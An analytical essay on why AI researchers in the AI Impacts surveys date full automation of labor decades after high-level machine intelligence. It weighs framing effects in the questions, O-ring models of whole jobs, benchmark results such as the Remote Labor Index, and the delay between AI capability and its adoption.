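These problems affect FAOL far more than HLMI. In 2023 the group's 50% date for HLMI was 2047, which was 24 years away and well inside the range that the fixed-years questions usually cover. The 50% date for FAOL was 2116, which was 93 years away. To find it, AI Impacts had to read the curves of roughly half the respondents more than 40 years past the last point they were normally asked about. We should therefore trust 2116 less than 2047, even as a summary of what researchers believe. But the late date isn't simply a product of the curves, because respondents in the fixed-probabilities format name a year for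 50% themselves.

### How the curves become one date

AI Impacts gets a forecast for the group by averaging everyone's probabilities for each year. The published date is the year in which that average reaches 50%, not the average of people's own dates.

Suppose the curve of the respondent with the 97-year median is averaged with a curve of the same shape that reaches 50% after only 10 years. After 26 years, the first curve is at 17% and the second at 84%, so their average has passed 50%. The combined forecast therefore has a median of 26 years, while the average of the two medians is about 54 years.

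The method can also delay the group's date by decades if a large enough minority doubts the milestone, even when most people expect it fairly soon. If 40% of respondents give FAOL almost no chance of happening this century, the average probability among the other 60% has to reach about 83% before the whole group's average reaches 50%. This is one reason not to read 2116 as the year that a typical AI researcher has in mind.

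The answer format also makes a large difference. In 2023, respondents given the fixed-probabilities format put a 50% chance on HLMI within 17 years, while those given the fixed-years format put it within 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight both equally, which gives a combined answer of 24 years. The fixed-years format produced later dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But AI Impacts uses both formats for both milestones, so the gap between HLMI and FAOL remains after the formats are combined.

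### Treating the two questions as one

If HLMI and FAOL describe roughly the same event, the forecasts for them could be combined. Tom Adamczewski does this for the 2023 round in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and gets a combined 50% date of 2073. He would rather people quoted a range than a median, and his summary is that experts see a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103.

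His combined forecast puts less probability before 2048 and after 2103 than a simple average of the published HLMI and FAOL curves would, so he must have changed more than the choice of questions. In 2048 the HLMI curve is already above 50% and the FAOL curve is above 10%, so the average would be above 30%, compared with his 20%. In 2103 the FAOL curve is still below 50%, so the average would be below 75%, compared with his 80%.

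The 2073 date is meaningful only if the two questions are about the same thing. If they are, the wording pushed one group's forecasts too early, the other's too late, or both, and a date in between is a sensible hedge. But if respondents understood FAOL as a separate and more distant event, 2073 is too late for HLMI and too early for FAOL. Reporting a range doesn't solve this problem, but it makes clearer how much the answer depends on the question, which a headline figure of 2047 or 2116 hides.

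Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If someone has worked in an area for ten years and thinks it has covered a third of the distance, the area would need another 20 years at that pace. The median projection from the 2023 answers was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL.

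The calculation assumes a constant pace, but 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and 17% in the first half. Allowing for that would shorten the estimate. But 19 years is the median across areas, and HLMI requires machines to master the slowest area too.

Other forecasters also tend to give dates closer to the HLMI date than to the FAOL date. Grace and colleagues list several forecasts based on people's judgment. The forecasting platform Metaculus had a median of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, and Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave 2043. The FAOL date is later than every judgment-based forecast in their list. Forecasts built on explicit models range more widely, from 2052 to beyond the year 3000. These forecasts are weak evidence that the HLMI date is right, because many of them are about artificial general intelligence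 or an economic transformation, neither of which requires machines to be better and cheaper at everything.

### Forecasts for single tasks and occupations

In 2023, respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do 39 narrower tasks, with about 250 estimates for each. They expected 33 of the tasks to be feasible within ten years. The tasks they expected to become feasible last were installing the electrical wiring in a new home (17 years), researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper (19 years), proving theorems publishable in the top mathematics journals (22 years) and solving a long-standing problem in mathematics such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (27 years).

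The last of these implies 2050, three years after the HLMI date, by which machines are supposed to have a 50% chance of being better than people at every task. This may not be a contradiction, since nobody could solve most of these problems either, and machines could become better mathematicians than any human without solving one. But it suggests that people don't go through the hardest tasks they can think of when they forecast a date for "every task". The FAOL date is 66 years after 2050, much later than the date for any task on the list.

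Grace and colleagues chart truck driver and retail salesperson, two of the four occupations that respondents date before FAOL, among the milestones with 50% dates up to about the mid-2030s. They put the other two, surgeon and AI researcher, on a second chart with a much longer scale, alongside house wiring and the Millennium Prize problems. Respondents therefore expect machines to be capable of two very common jobs within little more than a decade, even though they date FAOL about a century away.

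The forecasts for all four occupations moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. The order of the milestones on the chart shows that the date for AI researcher fell by more than the 13 years for HLMI but less than the 48 for FAOL, while the date for surgeon fell by less than 13 years. Respondents in both 2022 and 2023 still gave later dates for truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon than respondents in 2016 had, and an earlier date only for AI researcher. The narrow tasks show much the same pattern, with later dates in the newer surveys for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with 2016.

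In the preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues sort the 2023 answers about the last occupation to become automatable into the job families of O\*NET. These were the five most common:

| Job family | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

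Respondents most often chose the occupational family that includes computer scientists, followed by other scientists. They may know better than anyone what makes research hard to automate, or they may overrate the difficulty of their own work. They had also just estimated when AI researchers would be automated, which could have made them think of research.

The top five families include no manual trades, such as construction workers, plumbers or mechanics, although house wiring was one of the tasks expected to take longest to automate on the other list. Surgeons and nurses work with their hands, so some of the 56 healthcare answers may reflect doubts about robots. But most people who picked one of these five families expected the last job automated to be one that people do largely by thinking or by dealing with other people.

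## The view that the gap comes from how the questions are asked

AI Impacts assigns the HLMI and FAOL questions at random, so the 69-year gap between the answers in 2023 must come from the questions. They may describe two different events, one of which researchers expect decades after the other. Or they may describe the same event in two ways, and the difference in wording changed the answer, which psychologists call a framing effect.

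Grace and colleagues say only that the gap would seem to be a framing effect insofar as HLMI and FAOL are the same event. Tom Adamczewski goes further in his reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts, where he thinks it legitimate to treat them as two framings of one question. He notes that the earlier analyses already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ a lot, so anyone who refuses to combine HLMI with FAOL should keep those separate too. This is a fair point about consistency, but the cases aren't quite alike, because the two answer formats share one definition of HLMI, while HLMI and FAOL are defined separately and people disagree about whether the definitions are equivalent.

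On the framing view, researchers probably had neither 2047 nor 2116 in mind before they took the survey. Adamczewski says a purist might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable". In that case, the answer depends largely on the choice of question, and most writers choose HLMI. He checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

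### How large the effect would have to be

The gap is already there in the raw answers, before anyone fits curves to them or averages those curves. These are the median answers from 2023, as Adamczewski reports them:

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
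| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The periods in the last row differ because AI Impacts once mistakenly wrote 40 years instead of 50 in the HLMI question, and kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable. The mistake can't explain the gap, since the FAOL group was asked about a period ten years longer and still gave a much lower probability.

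Wording can certainly change these forecasts. In 2023 the answer format alone doubled the forecast time until HLMI, from 17 years to 34. The forecast time until FAOL is nearly four times that for HLMI, 93 years compared with 24. To explain the whole gap, a framing effect would have to nearly quadruple the forecast time, which is about the same as applying the format effect twice.

Larger framing effects exist. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the risk AI poses to humanity's existence. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when the question included example odds for other unlikely events. AI researchers have more training in numbers and know the subject better, so they should be harder to sway. Still, the study makes it hard to dismiss the framing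 explanation just because the gap is so big.

### The assumption that science continues undisturbed

Only the respondents asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without disruption, so those asked about FAOL may have given later dates to allow for wars and collapses.

In the fixed-years format, the average chance of HLMI within ten years was 18.3%, and the average chance of FAOL was 6.0%. Suppose that FAOL is no harder than HLMI and that the whole difference comes from fear that some disaster will derail AI research. The chance of avoiding such a disaster for those ten years could then be at most about one in three (6.0/18.3), so respondents would have had to see at least about a two in three chance of one by 2033.

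The figures for 20 years are 34.7% and 12.3%, which again allow about a one in three chance of escaping disruption. So respondents would also have had to expect nearly all of the danger in the first decade and hardly any in the second. It is hard to think of a disaster that fits this pattern. The Covid pandemic didn't set AI back by decades, and a nuclear war is no more likely in the first decade than in the second.

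Some respondents may have imagined AI itself causing the disruption, or governments halting research. But the median respondent put the probability of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at only 5% or 10%, depending on the question. This assumption might explain a few years of the gap, but not most of it.

### The examples that come first

Respondents estimate when four occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, will become automatable, and then do the same for an occupation they expect to be among the last, before they estimate a date for FAOL. Grace and colleagues suggest that answering these questions first might have changed the FAOL answers.

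It is less clear what the HLMI group had in mind. Some readers assume that these respondents first dated four of the 39 narrower tasks, which would have been much easier examples. If AI Impacts drew the four tasks evenly from the list, about half of the respondents would have seen only tasks that the group as a whole expected within ten years. Everyone in the FAOL group, by contrast, had to think about surgeons and AI researchers, whose forecast dates are later than those for any of the 39 tasks.

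But in the 2022 questionnaire the HLMI question is in part one and the narrower tasks are in part five. If AI Impacts kept that order in 2023, the only example the HLMI group had seen was the jury member in the definition. The contrast would then be between people who had just tried to think of the hardest job they could and people who hadn't.

In either case the request to name a late occupation is probably the strongest prompt. FAOL can't arrive before the last occupation becomes automatable, so a respondent who has just written "judge, 80 years" can hardly answer 30 years for FAOL. The changes between the 2022 and 2023 surveys fit this account. Grace and colleagues compared the 50% dates from the fixed-probabilities format, leaving out the most extreme answers:

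| Milestone | Years earlier in 2023 than in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Truck driver | No change |
| Retail salesperson | 3 |
| Surgeon | 6 |
| HLMI | 12 |
| AI researcher | 22 |
| Respondent's own choice of a late occupation | 32 |
| FAOL | 38 |

The FAOL date moved about as much as the date for the late occupation, which is what we would expect if people base one on the other. But the margins of error are wide, and the true change could be anywhere from 5 to 59 years for the late occupation and from 13 to 62 years for FAOL.

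If the examples cause the gap, either date could be the distorted one. The right way to answer a question about "all occupations" or "every task" is to look for the hardest case, and the HLMI group may not have done this. But someone who has just focused on the hardest job to automate may overestimate how long automating it will take.

### Reading "automation of labor" as adoption

"Full automation of labor" (FAOL) sounds like an economy without workers. In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues write that, based on their experience testing the questions, some respondents may have read FAOL as requiring that automation actually be adopted, contrary to the wording. The journal version omits this suggestion. The mistake is easy to make, and Sarma and colleagues made it in a report on forecasting.

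However, the same respondents expected truck drivers and retail salespeople to become automatable within little more than a decade. If they had been thinking of adoption, they would have had to allow time for haulage firms to replace their trucks and for shops to change how they sell. So most of them seem to have followed the instruction about feasibility at the start of the block. The misreading would have to begin later, at the phrase "full automation of labor".

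Hardly anyone answered "never" for FAOL, though people who had adoption in mind might also be expected to, because law or custom could keep a few jobs human indefinitely. AI Impacts recorded "never" as 100 million years, and the average answer for a 50% chance of FAOL in the fixed-probabilities format was about 784,000 years. Nearly 400 people answered in that format, so about three of them said "never".

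The FAOL answers look as if respondents understood the question in different ways. Adamczewski finds that the probabilities they gave for FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 form two large clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty. The HLMI answers never split this sharply. Two readings of the question would produce this pattern, but so would disagreement about how hard the last jobs are to automate.

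Another part of the survey, which bears more directly on adoption, asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. For near-full automation of labor that leaves most people economically powerless, 47% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. That is a lot of concern about actual automation before the mid-2050s, given that the same population's forecast for feasibility is 2116. But Grace and colleagues note that the ratings don't separate likelihood from severity, so respondents may have been concerned about an outcome they thought unlikely but very bad.

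### Reading "task" as something narrow

Respondents may also have taken "task" to mean something short and well specified, such as transcribing a recording. HLMI would then leave out much of what people do at work, including deciding what needs doing in the first place. (The preprint mentions a related possibility, that people included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks.)

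One pair of questions covers AI research both as a task and as an occupation. Respondents expected that in 19 years AI would be able to take a one-sentence research question, carry out a machine learning study, and write a publishable paper. They expected it to take more than 27 years for AI to be able to do the whole job of an AI researcher. The difference may arise because a researcher also has to find the question. But the two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because the task only has to be feasible for a leading laboratory, while the occupation has to be done better and more cheaply than people do it.

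Unlike the others, this explanation combines a misreading with a real belief. Respondents who read "task" narrowly would give a later date for FAOL than for HLMI only if they also think whole jobs are harder to automate than those tasks. If so, the FAOL date better reflects what researchers think about machines replacing human workers, and the HLMI date is misleading.

### Checks from inside the survey

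Respondents dated two of the four ordinary occupations later than HLMI. That should not happen if the whole gap came from the word "all" in the FAOL question, with people imagining one last job that would take a century to automate. When Grace and colleagues put the 2023 milestones in order of date, surgeon and AI researcher both come after the Millennium Prize task, which respondents expected in 2050. Both are therefore at least three years after HLMI. The difference was larger in 2022. According to AI Impacts, the date for AI researchers was about 25 years later in that survey than in 2023, so it must have been around 2075 or after, while HLMI was at 2060.

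These forecasts can't both be right unless a job is more than its tasks. Respondents dated these two occupations before they were asked to think of an occupation that would be automated late, so that prompt can't have caused the later date. The later date must come either from asking about occupations instead of tasks, or from asking about a specific and difficult job.

Respondents also estimated how likely AI is to be vastly better than humans at all professions after HLMI, which provides a further check. The median answers were 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty. (Grace and colleagues seem to treat "professions" and "tasks" as interchangeable, using the first in the text and the second in the chart caption.) Machines vastly better than people at every profession would presumably meet the FAOL definition if they were also cheaper. So if HLMI came in 2047, the typical respondent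 would expect FAOL to be more likely than not by 2077, which seems to fit badly with the FAOL forecast of 2116.

The conflict is weaker than it looks, because one can't just add 30 years to a median. A 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 60% chance of vastly better machines within thirty years of HLMI together imply only that such machines have at least a 30% chance of existing by 2077 (0.5 × 0.6). The forecast for FAOL probably also reaches 30% by 2077, since Adamczewski's rerun of the original method gave FAOL a 20% chance by 2051 and a 50% chance by 2110.

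Consider a hypothetical forecaster who gives HLMI a 55% chance of arriving in 2045 and a 45% chance of arriving in 2150. She thinks there is a 60% chance that vastly better machines will follow 20 years after HLMI, and a 40% chance that they will take 200 years. She therefore gives such machines a 33% chance of arriving by 2065, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until 2170. Her median dates for the two events are 125 years apart, even though she thinks the most likely delay between them is 20 years.

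Combining a median answer about the years after HLMI with dates that come from averaging everyone's curves is also a problem, because any one person may not hold both views. The answers about professions therefore give the framing view some support, but much less than the dates for surgeons and AI researchers do.

### Why the gap might still reflect a real belief

The gap has appeared in four rounds, with mostly different respondents, and in 2023 it appeared in both answer formats. The two forecasts have also moved together since 2022. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the wait for HLMI fell by 37% and the wait for FAOL by 35%. By the next survey they had fallen by a further 25% and 20%. If the FAOL answers merely reflected confusion, news about AI would be unlikely to shorten both waits by such similar proportions. Researchers seem more likely to have a rough sense of how fast AI is moving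 and to believe that automating every job will take much longer than mastering tasks. Between 2016 and 2022, however, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later, although this may be due to chance because so few people gave a date for FAOL in those rounds.

The gap's repetition across surveys rules out chance, but it could still reflect a stable effect of the questionnaire rather than a stable belief. AI Impacts asked about HLMI and FAOL in nearly the same way each time, so any effect of the wording should have recurred. The fixed-years format also produces later dates each time, and nobody concludes from this that researchers believe in two different arrival dates for HLMI.

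### Experiments that would decide it

The most direct test is to ask the same people both questions. AI Impacts could ask half of them about HLMI first and the other half about FAOL first, then show everyone the two definitions side by side and let them revise their answers. If most people moved their two dates close together, the gap would look like a framing effect. If they still put FAOL decades later, AI Impacts could ask them why. It would need to keep the original answers, because some people will change a date just to seem consistent.

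Other versions of the questionnaire could isolate the separate causes:

| Change | Expected result if the cause matters |
|---|---|
| Add the assumption about undisturbed science to the FAOL question | Earlier FAOL date |
| Ask about FAOL without any occupations beforehand | Earlier FAOL date |
| Have people name and date a late task before HLMI | Later HLMI date |
| Drop the name "full automation of labor" and keep the definition | Earlier FAOL date |
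| State that a whole job counts as a task | Later HLMI date |

Part of this can be tested without a new survey, since AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers. Each respondent dated only a few of the 39 tasks, so researchers can check whether people who happened to get harder ones gave later dates for HLMI. If each task was equally likely to be assigned, a little over a third of respondents got at least one of the four hardest. But the test is informative only if the tasks came before the HLMI question. If they came afterwards, as in the 2022 questionnaire, they couldn't have influenced the answer, and finding no difference wouldn't be evidence about whether examples matter.

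The answers from the FAOL group allow a better test. Each person in it gave dates for both FAOL and an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. If they understood FAOL as defined, the two dates should be close together. If many people put FAOL decades after that occupation, they were probably counting something else, such as the time employers take to adopt the machines.

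## The view that whole jobs are harder to automate than tasks

Researchers may expect full automation of labor (FAOL) decades after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) because they think machines could do every task in a job and still be unable to do the whole job. If so, the gap reflects a real belief about work that many people would share after thinking about their own jobs.

A wedding planner's tasks, for example, include comparing caterers' quotes, writing invitations and drawing up a seating plan. But first she has to work out what the couple want, even when they disagree and neither has said so. The seating plan depends on the guest list, which depends on the size of the room and the budget, so one change can mean redoing everything else. If the caterer goes bankrupt a week before the wedding, she has no instructions to follow. She is also responsible for the whole day, so getting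 19 of the 20 arrangements right isn't enough.

These parts of the job are also hard to teach a machine. Exceptions are rare, so there are few examples to learn from, and it may take months to find out whether a decision was good.

### One weak step

Economists have a model of work in which a single failure spoils the result. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the seal that malfunctioned in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. He describes a production process with n tasks and gives each worker a quality q, the share of the product's full value that survives her work on average. A q of 0.95 could mean that she does the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product the other 5%. Expected output is

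E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here k is capital, α measures how strongly output responds to capital, and B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if everyone worked perfectly. Because the qualities multiply, good work on one task can't make up for bad work on another. A restaurant also can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

Suppose a job has 20 steps, a mistake in any step spoils the result, and mistakes are independent. The table shows how often the job is completed without a mistake.

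| Who does the 20 steps | Average reliability per step | Faultless results |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, 95% reliable at each | 95% | 36% |
| Machine, 99% reliable at each | 99% | 82% |
| Machine, 99.9% reliable at 18 and 50% at two | 95% | 25% |
| Machine, 99.9% reliable at 18; person, 95% at two | 99% | 89% |

Even a machine that is 95% reliable at each step spoils the job almost two times in three. The last two rows show why a person may stay on the job even after machines have mastered most of the work. Having a person do the two difficult steps raises the share of faultless results from 25% to 89%.

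The economist David Autor applied Kremer's idea to automation in 2015. The literature review *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes his argument that when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add the worker's time to the model. The blog post *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* sets out the details. In their model, the quality of a task rises in proportion to the hours a worker spends on it, while a machine does any task at a fixed quality. Say a worker spends one hour on each of ten tasks and does each at quality 1. If machines take over five of them, she can spend two hours on each of the rest and do them at quality 2. Output then rises as long as the machines' quality is above 0.5, so even machines that do the tasks worse than she did can make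 the job more productive. Her pay may rise too. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices that simply add up the tasks AI can affect will overstate how many workers it displaces.

The last task is the hardest to automate. If machines do nine of the tasks at quality 2, she can spend all ten hours on the tenth and do it at quality 10. Although the machines do every task twice as well as she did when she had the whole job, giving them the last one would cut output by four-fifths. The example unrealistically assumes that quality rises in proportion to hours, when the tenth hour on a seating plan surely adds less than the first. But it shows another ambiguity in the HLMI question, which doesn't specify whether machines have to beat a worker who divides her time among ten tasks or one who can concentrate on a single task. A respondent who pictured the worker with ten tasks would give an earlier date.

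Jobs with few tasks should become automatable first. The blog post contrasts long-haul truckers, who mostly drive, with management consultants, who combine at least seven or eight tasks. AI Impacts' respondents also expect machines to be able to drive trucks long before they can do AI research, which suggests that many of them reason in a similar way.

### People make mistakes too

O-ring production explains why automating most of a job's tasks doesn't automate the job. It gives no reason to think that machines better than people at every task would fail at the whole job, because human errors multiply too. Kremer's q measures the mistakes of human workers, and he used it to explain how small differences in skill could produce huge income differences between rich and poor countries.

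The compounding of errors across the steps of a job protects human workers while machines are less reliable, but it widens the machines' lead once they are more reliable at every step. If a person is 95% reliable at each of 20 steps and a machine is 99% reliable, the person delivers a faultless result 36% of the time and the machine 82%. A lead of four percentage points per step becomes a lead of 46 points for the whole job.

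A whole job arguably requires something that isn't in any of its steps, such as noticing earlier mistakes or passing work on smoothly. But the need for smooth handovers can also be a reason to remove the last person from a process. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several adjacent steps as an unbroken chain. In this model, the usual rule of giving each step to whoever has the comparative advantage in it can fail. A firm might have AI do a step that a person would do better, because bringing her in would interrupt the chain.

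### Specified tasks and complete projects

If jobs are harder to automate than tasks, AI systems should do much better at well-specified tasks than at complete pieces of work. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval tests well-specified tasks. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) explains that OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US output and chose 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on computers. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote from a price list. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and pick the better one or declare a tie.

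*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 complete freelance projects, most of them bought from Upwork freelancers who had already done the work. Each project comes with a brief, the input files and the professional's finished product. One project is to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree care company, set to a recorded voiceover. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

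Brand and Burnham also discuss APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor with tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The AI has to find what it needs among duplicate files and half-finished projects that have nothing to do with the task. They give the best scores as of February 2026:

| Benchmark | What the AI receives | Average human time | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
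| GDPval | A specified task and only the relevant files | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | A specified task among many irrelevant files | 2 hours | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief for a complete project | 29 hours | 4% |

The best score on the Remote Labor Index has since risen from 2.5%, when the index came out in October 2025, to 15.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed that share of the projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in mid-2026. Newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, would probably do better.

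Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale AI, budgeted $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. The median project had cost $200 when a person did it.

The difference between 74% and 4% is weaker evidence than it looks that whole assignments are harder than tasks, because the two benchmarks also cover different kinds of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and the Remote Labor Index mostly of design, video, audio and 3D models, which AI systems handle less well. They struggle even with some quick jobs of this kind, such as transcribing music. The index also understated what AI could do at first, because the systems had only an hour per project and little of the software they needed. They now get up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, so some of the rise to 15.8% comes from the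 extra time and software.

APEX-Agents may be better evidence for the view. It covers office work, and its tasks are much shorter than GDPval's, yet the best score was far lower. Its tasks include irrelevant files, and working out which information matters is a part of many jobs that task lists tend to omit. However, the tasks were also revised to make them harder for AI models, and the answers are graded differently, so the irrelevant files may account for only some of the difference.

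Epoch AI has tested models on something closer to a real job by giving them work that its own staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and having them gather the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the points in the scoring guide on average. That doesn't mean they finished 65% of the tasks. A research plan that meets two-thirds of the requirements may still be useless, for the reason Kremer gives.

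None of this tests the hardest parts of the wedding planner's job. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. The original freelancer may have had to find out what the client wanted, but the AI gets a finished brief. GDPval tasks also involve no conversation or feedback. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) points out that GDPval's 44 occupations are less than 5% of those in the United States. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores wouldn't mean AI could do whole jobs. They expect people to spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

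AI systems are still poor at checking work. For a project that involved redesigning a bathroom, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a malformed 3D model. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators, but the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the evaluators passed 6.3%. The Center says this is because judging the work properly means opening the files in professional software, which AI systems don't yet do reliably. But it found that results improve when a second AI system criticizes the work and the first revises it. Checking therefore looks like another task that AI systems currently do badly and that engineers can work on separately.

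### Whether mistakes pile up in longer work

If a machine were equally reliable at every step, it would fail far more often at long tasks than at short ones. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, provide a way to check this. They selected tasks from the O\*NET database that a language model seemed likely to shorten by at least 10%. They gave 41 models about 12,000 examples of more than 6,000 such tasks, and asked people with experience of the work how a manager would rate the results.

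Across all models, 60% of the results were good enough to use without edits, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. HLMI requires machines to be better than people, so the 27% figure is the closest to the survey's question, although it is an average that includes older and smaller models.

Success depended little on task length. When a task took people ten times as long, the share of usable results fell by only about 6.6 percentage points, from 60% to roughly 53%. If a task ten times as long had ten times as many steps, each with the same independent risk of ruining the result, the share would have fallen to 0.6% (0.6^10). The Center for AI Safety finds that success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't decline as projects get longer.

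So mistakes don't seem to accumulate as the simple 20-step calculation assumes. Models may recover from some errors, or longer tasks may not contain many more steps that depend on one another. This weakens the O-ring argument about individual assignments. It is weaker evidence about whole jobs, because Mertens and colleagues didn't test whether a model could manage dozens of tasks at once over several months.

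They also estimate that the models' failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that continues, the best models will produce usable results for 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030, which they consider an upper bound because progress may slow. Even at those rates, a model doing a job made up of 20 such tasks would produce usable results for all 20 only 8% to 54% of the time, if failures were independent. Whether a person would do better depends on how often people fail at the same tasks.

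These estimates can be used to test roughly whether reliability could explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL. Suppose respondents thought a 5% failure rate was good enough for HLMI but whole jobs required 0.1%. The failure rate would have to fall by a factor of 50, which takes between five and six halvings, or 12 to 16 years at the current pace. For the gap to be 56 years, as in the 2024 survey, jobs would have to require a failure rate at least a million times lower than tasks do. The pace is estimated from only about 15 months of data on text-based tasks, so it could easily change. But unless progress slows a great deal, the need for greater reliability explains a gap of a decade or two much more easily than one of half a century.

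### Radiology

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Reading medical images seemed an ideal task for AI, since the input is a picture and the output is a finding that doctors can often verify later.

But radiologists do more than read images. They advise on which scan a patient needs, interpret unclear shadows using the patient's history, discuss them with the surgeon, and sometimes guide a needle to take a sample. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* counts more than 870 radiology AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. According to the post, the tools typically handle routine pattern recognition and leave doctors more time for difficult cases, patients and clinical judgment. Ten years after Hinton's remark, radiologists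 use these tools and still have their jobs.

The case of radiology supports the view that a job involves more than its best-known task. The approved tools also don't show that machines have mastered even image reading in the survey's sense, because a program can be approved without reading scans unaided or better than a radiologist.

The fact that radiologists still have jobs is weak evidence that machines can't do the rest of their work. Suppose software lets each radiologist handle twice as many scans. Hospitals would need half as many radiologists if the number of scans stayed the same, but just as many as before if scans became cheaper and doctors ordered twice as many. The number of jobs therefore depends on the demand for scans as well as on what the software can do. Hospitals might also have legal reasons to keep radiologists, or be slow to change, even if machines could do the entire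 job.

Steady employment does not mean that a job will last. Gans and Goldfarb find that automation may be worthwhile only when a firm automates several tasks together, even if the machines improve gradually. Radiologists could therefore become more valuable for years and then quickly lose much of their work.

Other evidence about employers has the same limitation. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms whether they would use AI instead of hiring a junior employee. Managers who read about tasks that require judgment and knowledge of the context were less willing to use AI than those who read about standardized tasks, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Managers evidently believe that such work is harder to hand over, but their answers don't show whether AI could do it. Wan and colleagues see a large difference between AI's ability and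 its use even for ordinary tasks. They find little use of Anthropic's Claude for 79% of the tasks where they predict AI would save workers substantial time.

### The reply that "every task" covers the whole job

People who think HLMI implies FAOL can accept all of this evidence, because in their view finding out what a couple want from their wedding, replacing a bankrupt caterer and checking a floor plan are tasks too.

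On this reading, each project in the Remote Labor Index is also a task, even if it takes a person 29 hours. An AI system that fails at one falls short of both HLMI and FAOL. The low scores are then a reason to expect both milestones later, but they don't explain why researchers expect FAOL 56 years after HLMI.

The evidence can explain a gap between the forecasts only if respondents read "task" narrowly, as something like a GDPval assignment. They would also need a reason to expect such a long delay, since the best score on complete projects rose sixfold in less than a year. The most plausible reason is that machines will take far longer to learn the parts of a job missing from these benchmarks, such as dealing with clients and handling the unexpected. But respondents who count those parts as tasks could expect them to take just as long, and would then give a later date for HLMI.

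## Whether use would follow ability within years or decades

Reaching full automation of labor (FAOL) would not by itself put anyone out of work. Machines might actually be doing all the work within a few years of that milestone, or only after several decades.

The delay between ability and use helps explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts only if some respondents misread FAOL as a question about adoption. Those respondents would have given later dates for FAOL partly because they expect employers to change slowly.

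### The case for decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the use of AI will lag far behind its abilities. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They reason that inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt those products are separate processes, each with its own pace.

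Narayanan described the stages for software engineering in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his keynote at the machine learning conference ICML. First, laboratories improve the language models, which they are doing quickly. Second, companies turn the models into products, such as agents that write code. Third, early users learn how to work with these products. Many programmers began by letting the agent write whatever it liked, found that this worked poorly for software that customers depend on, and developed more careful methods. Fourth, firms and whole industries reorganize. Narayanan thinks this last stage takes decades and has not really started, even in software. He speculates that companies might make their own tailored programs instead of buying them, which might leave software companies with little to sell.

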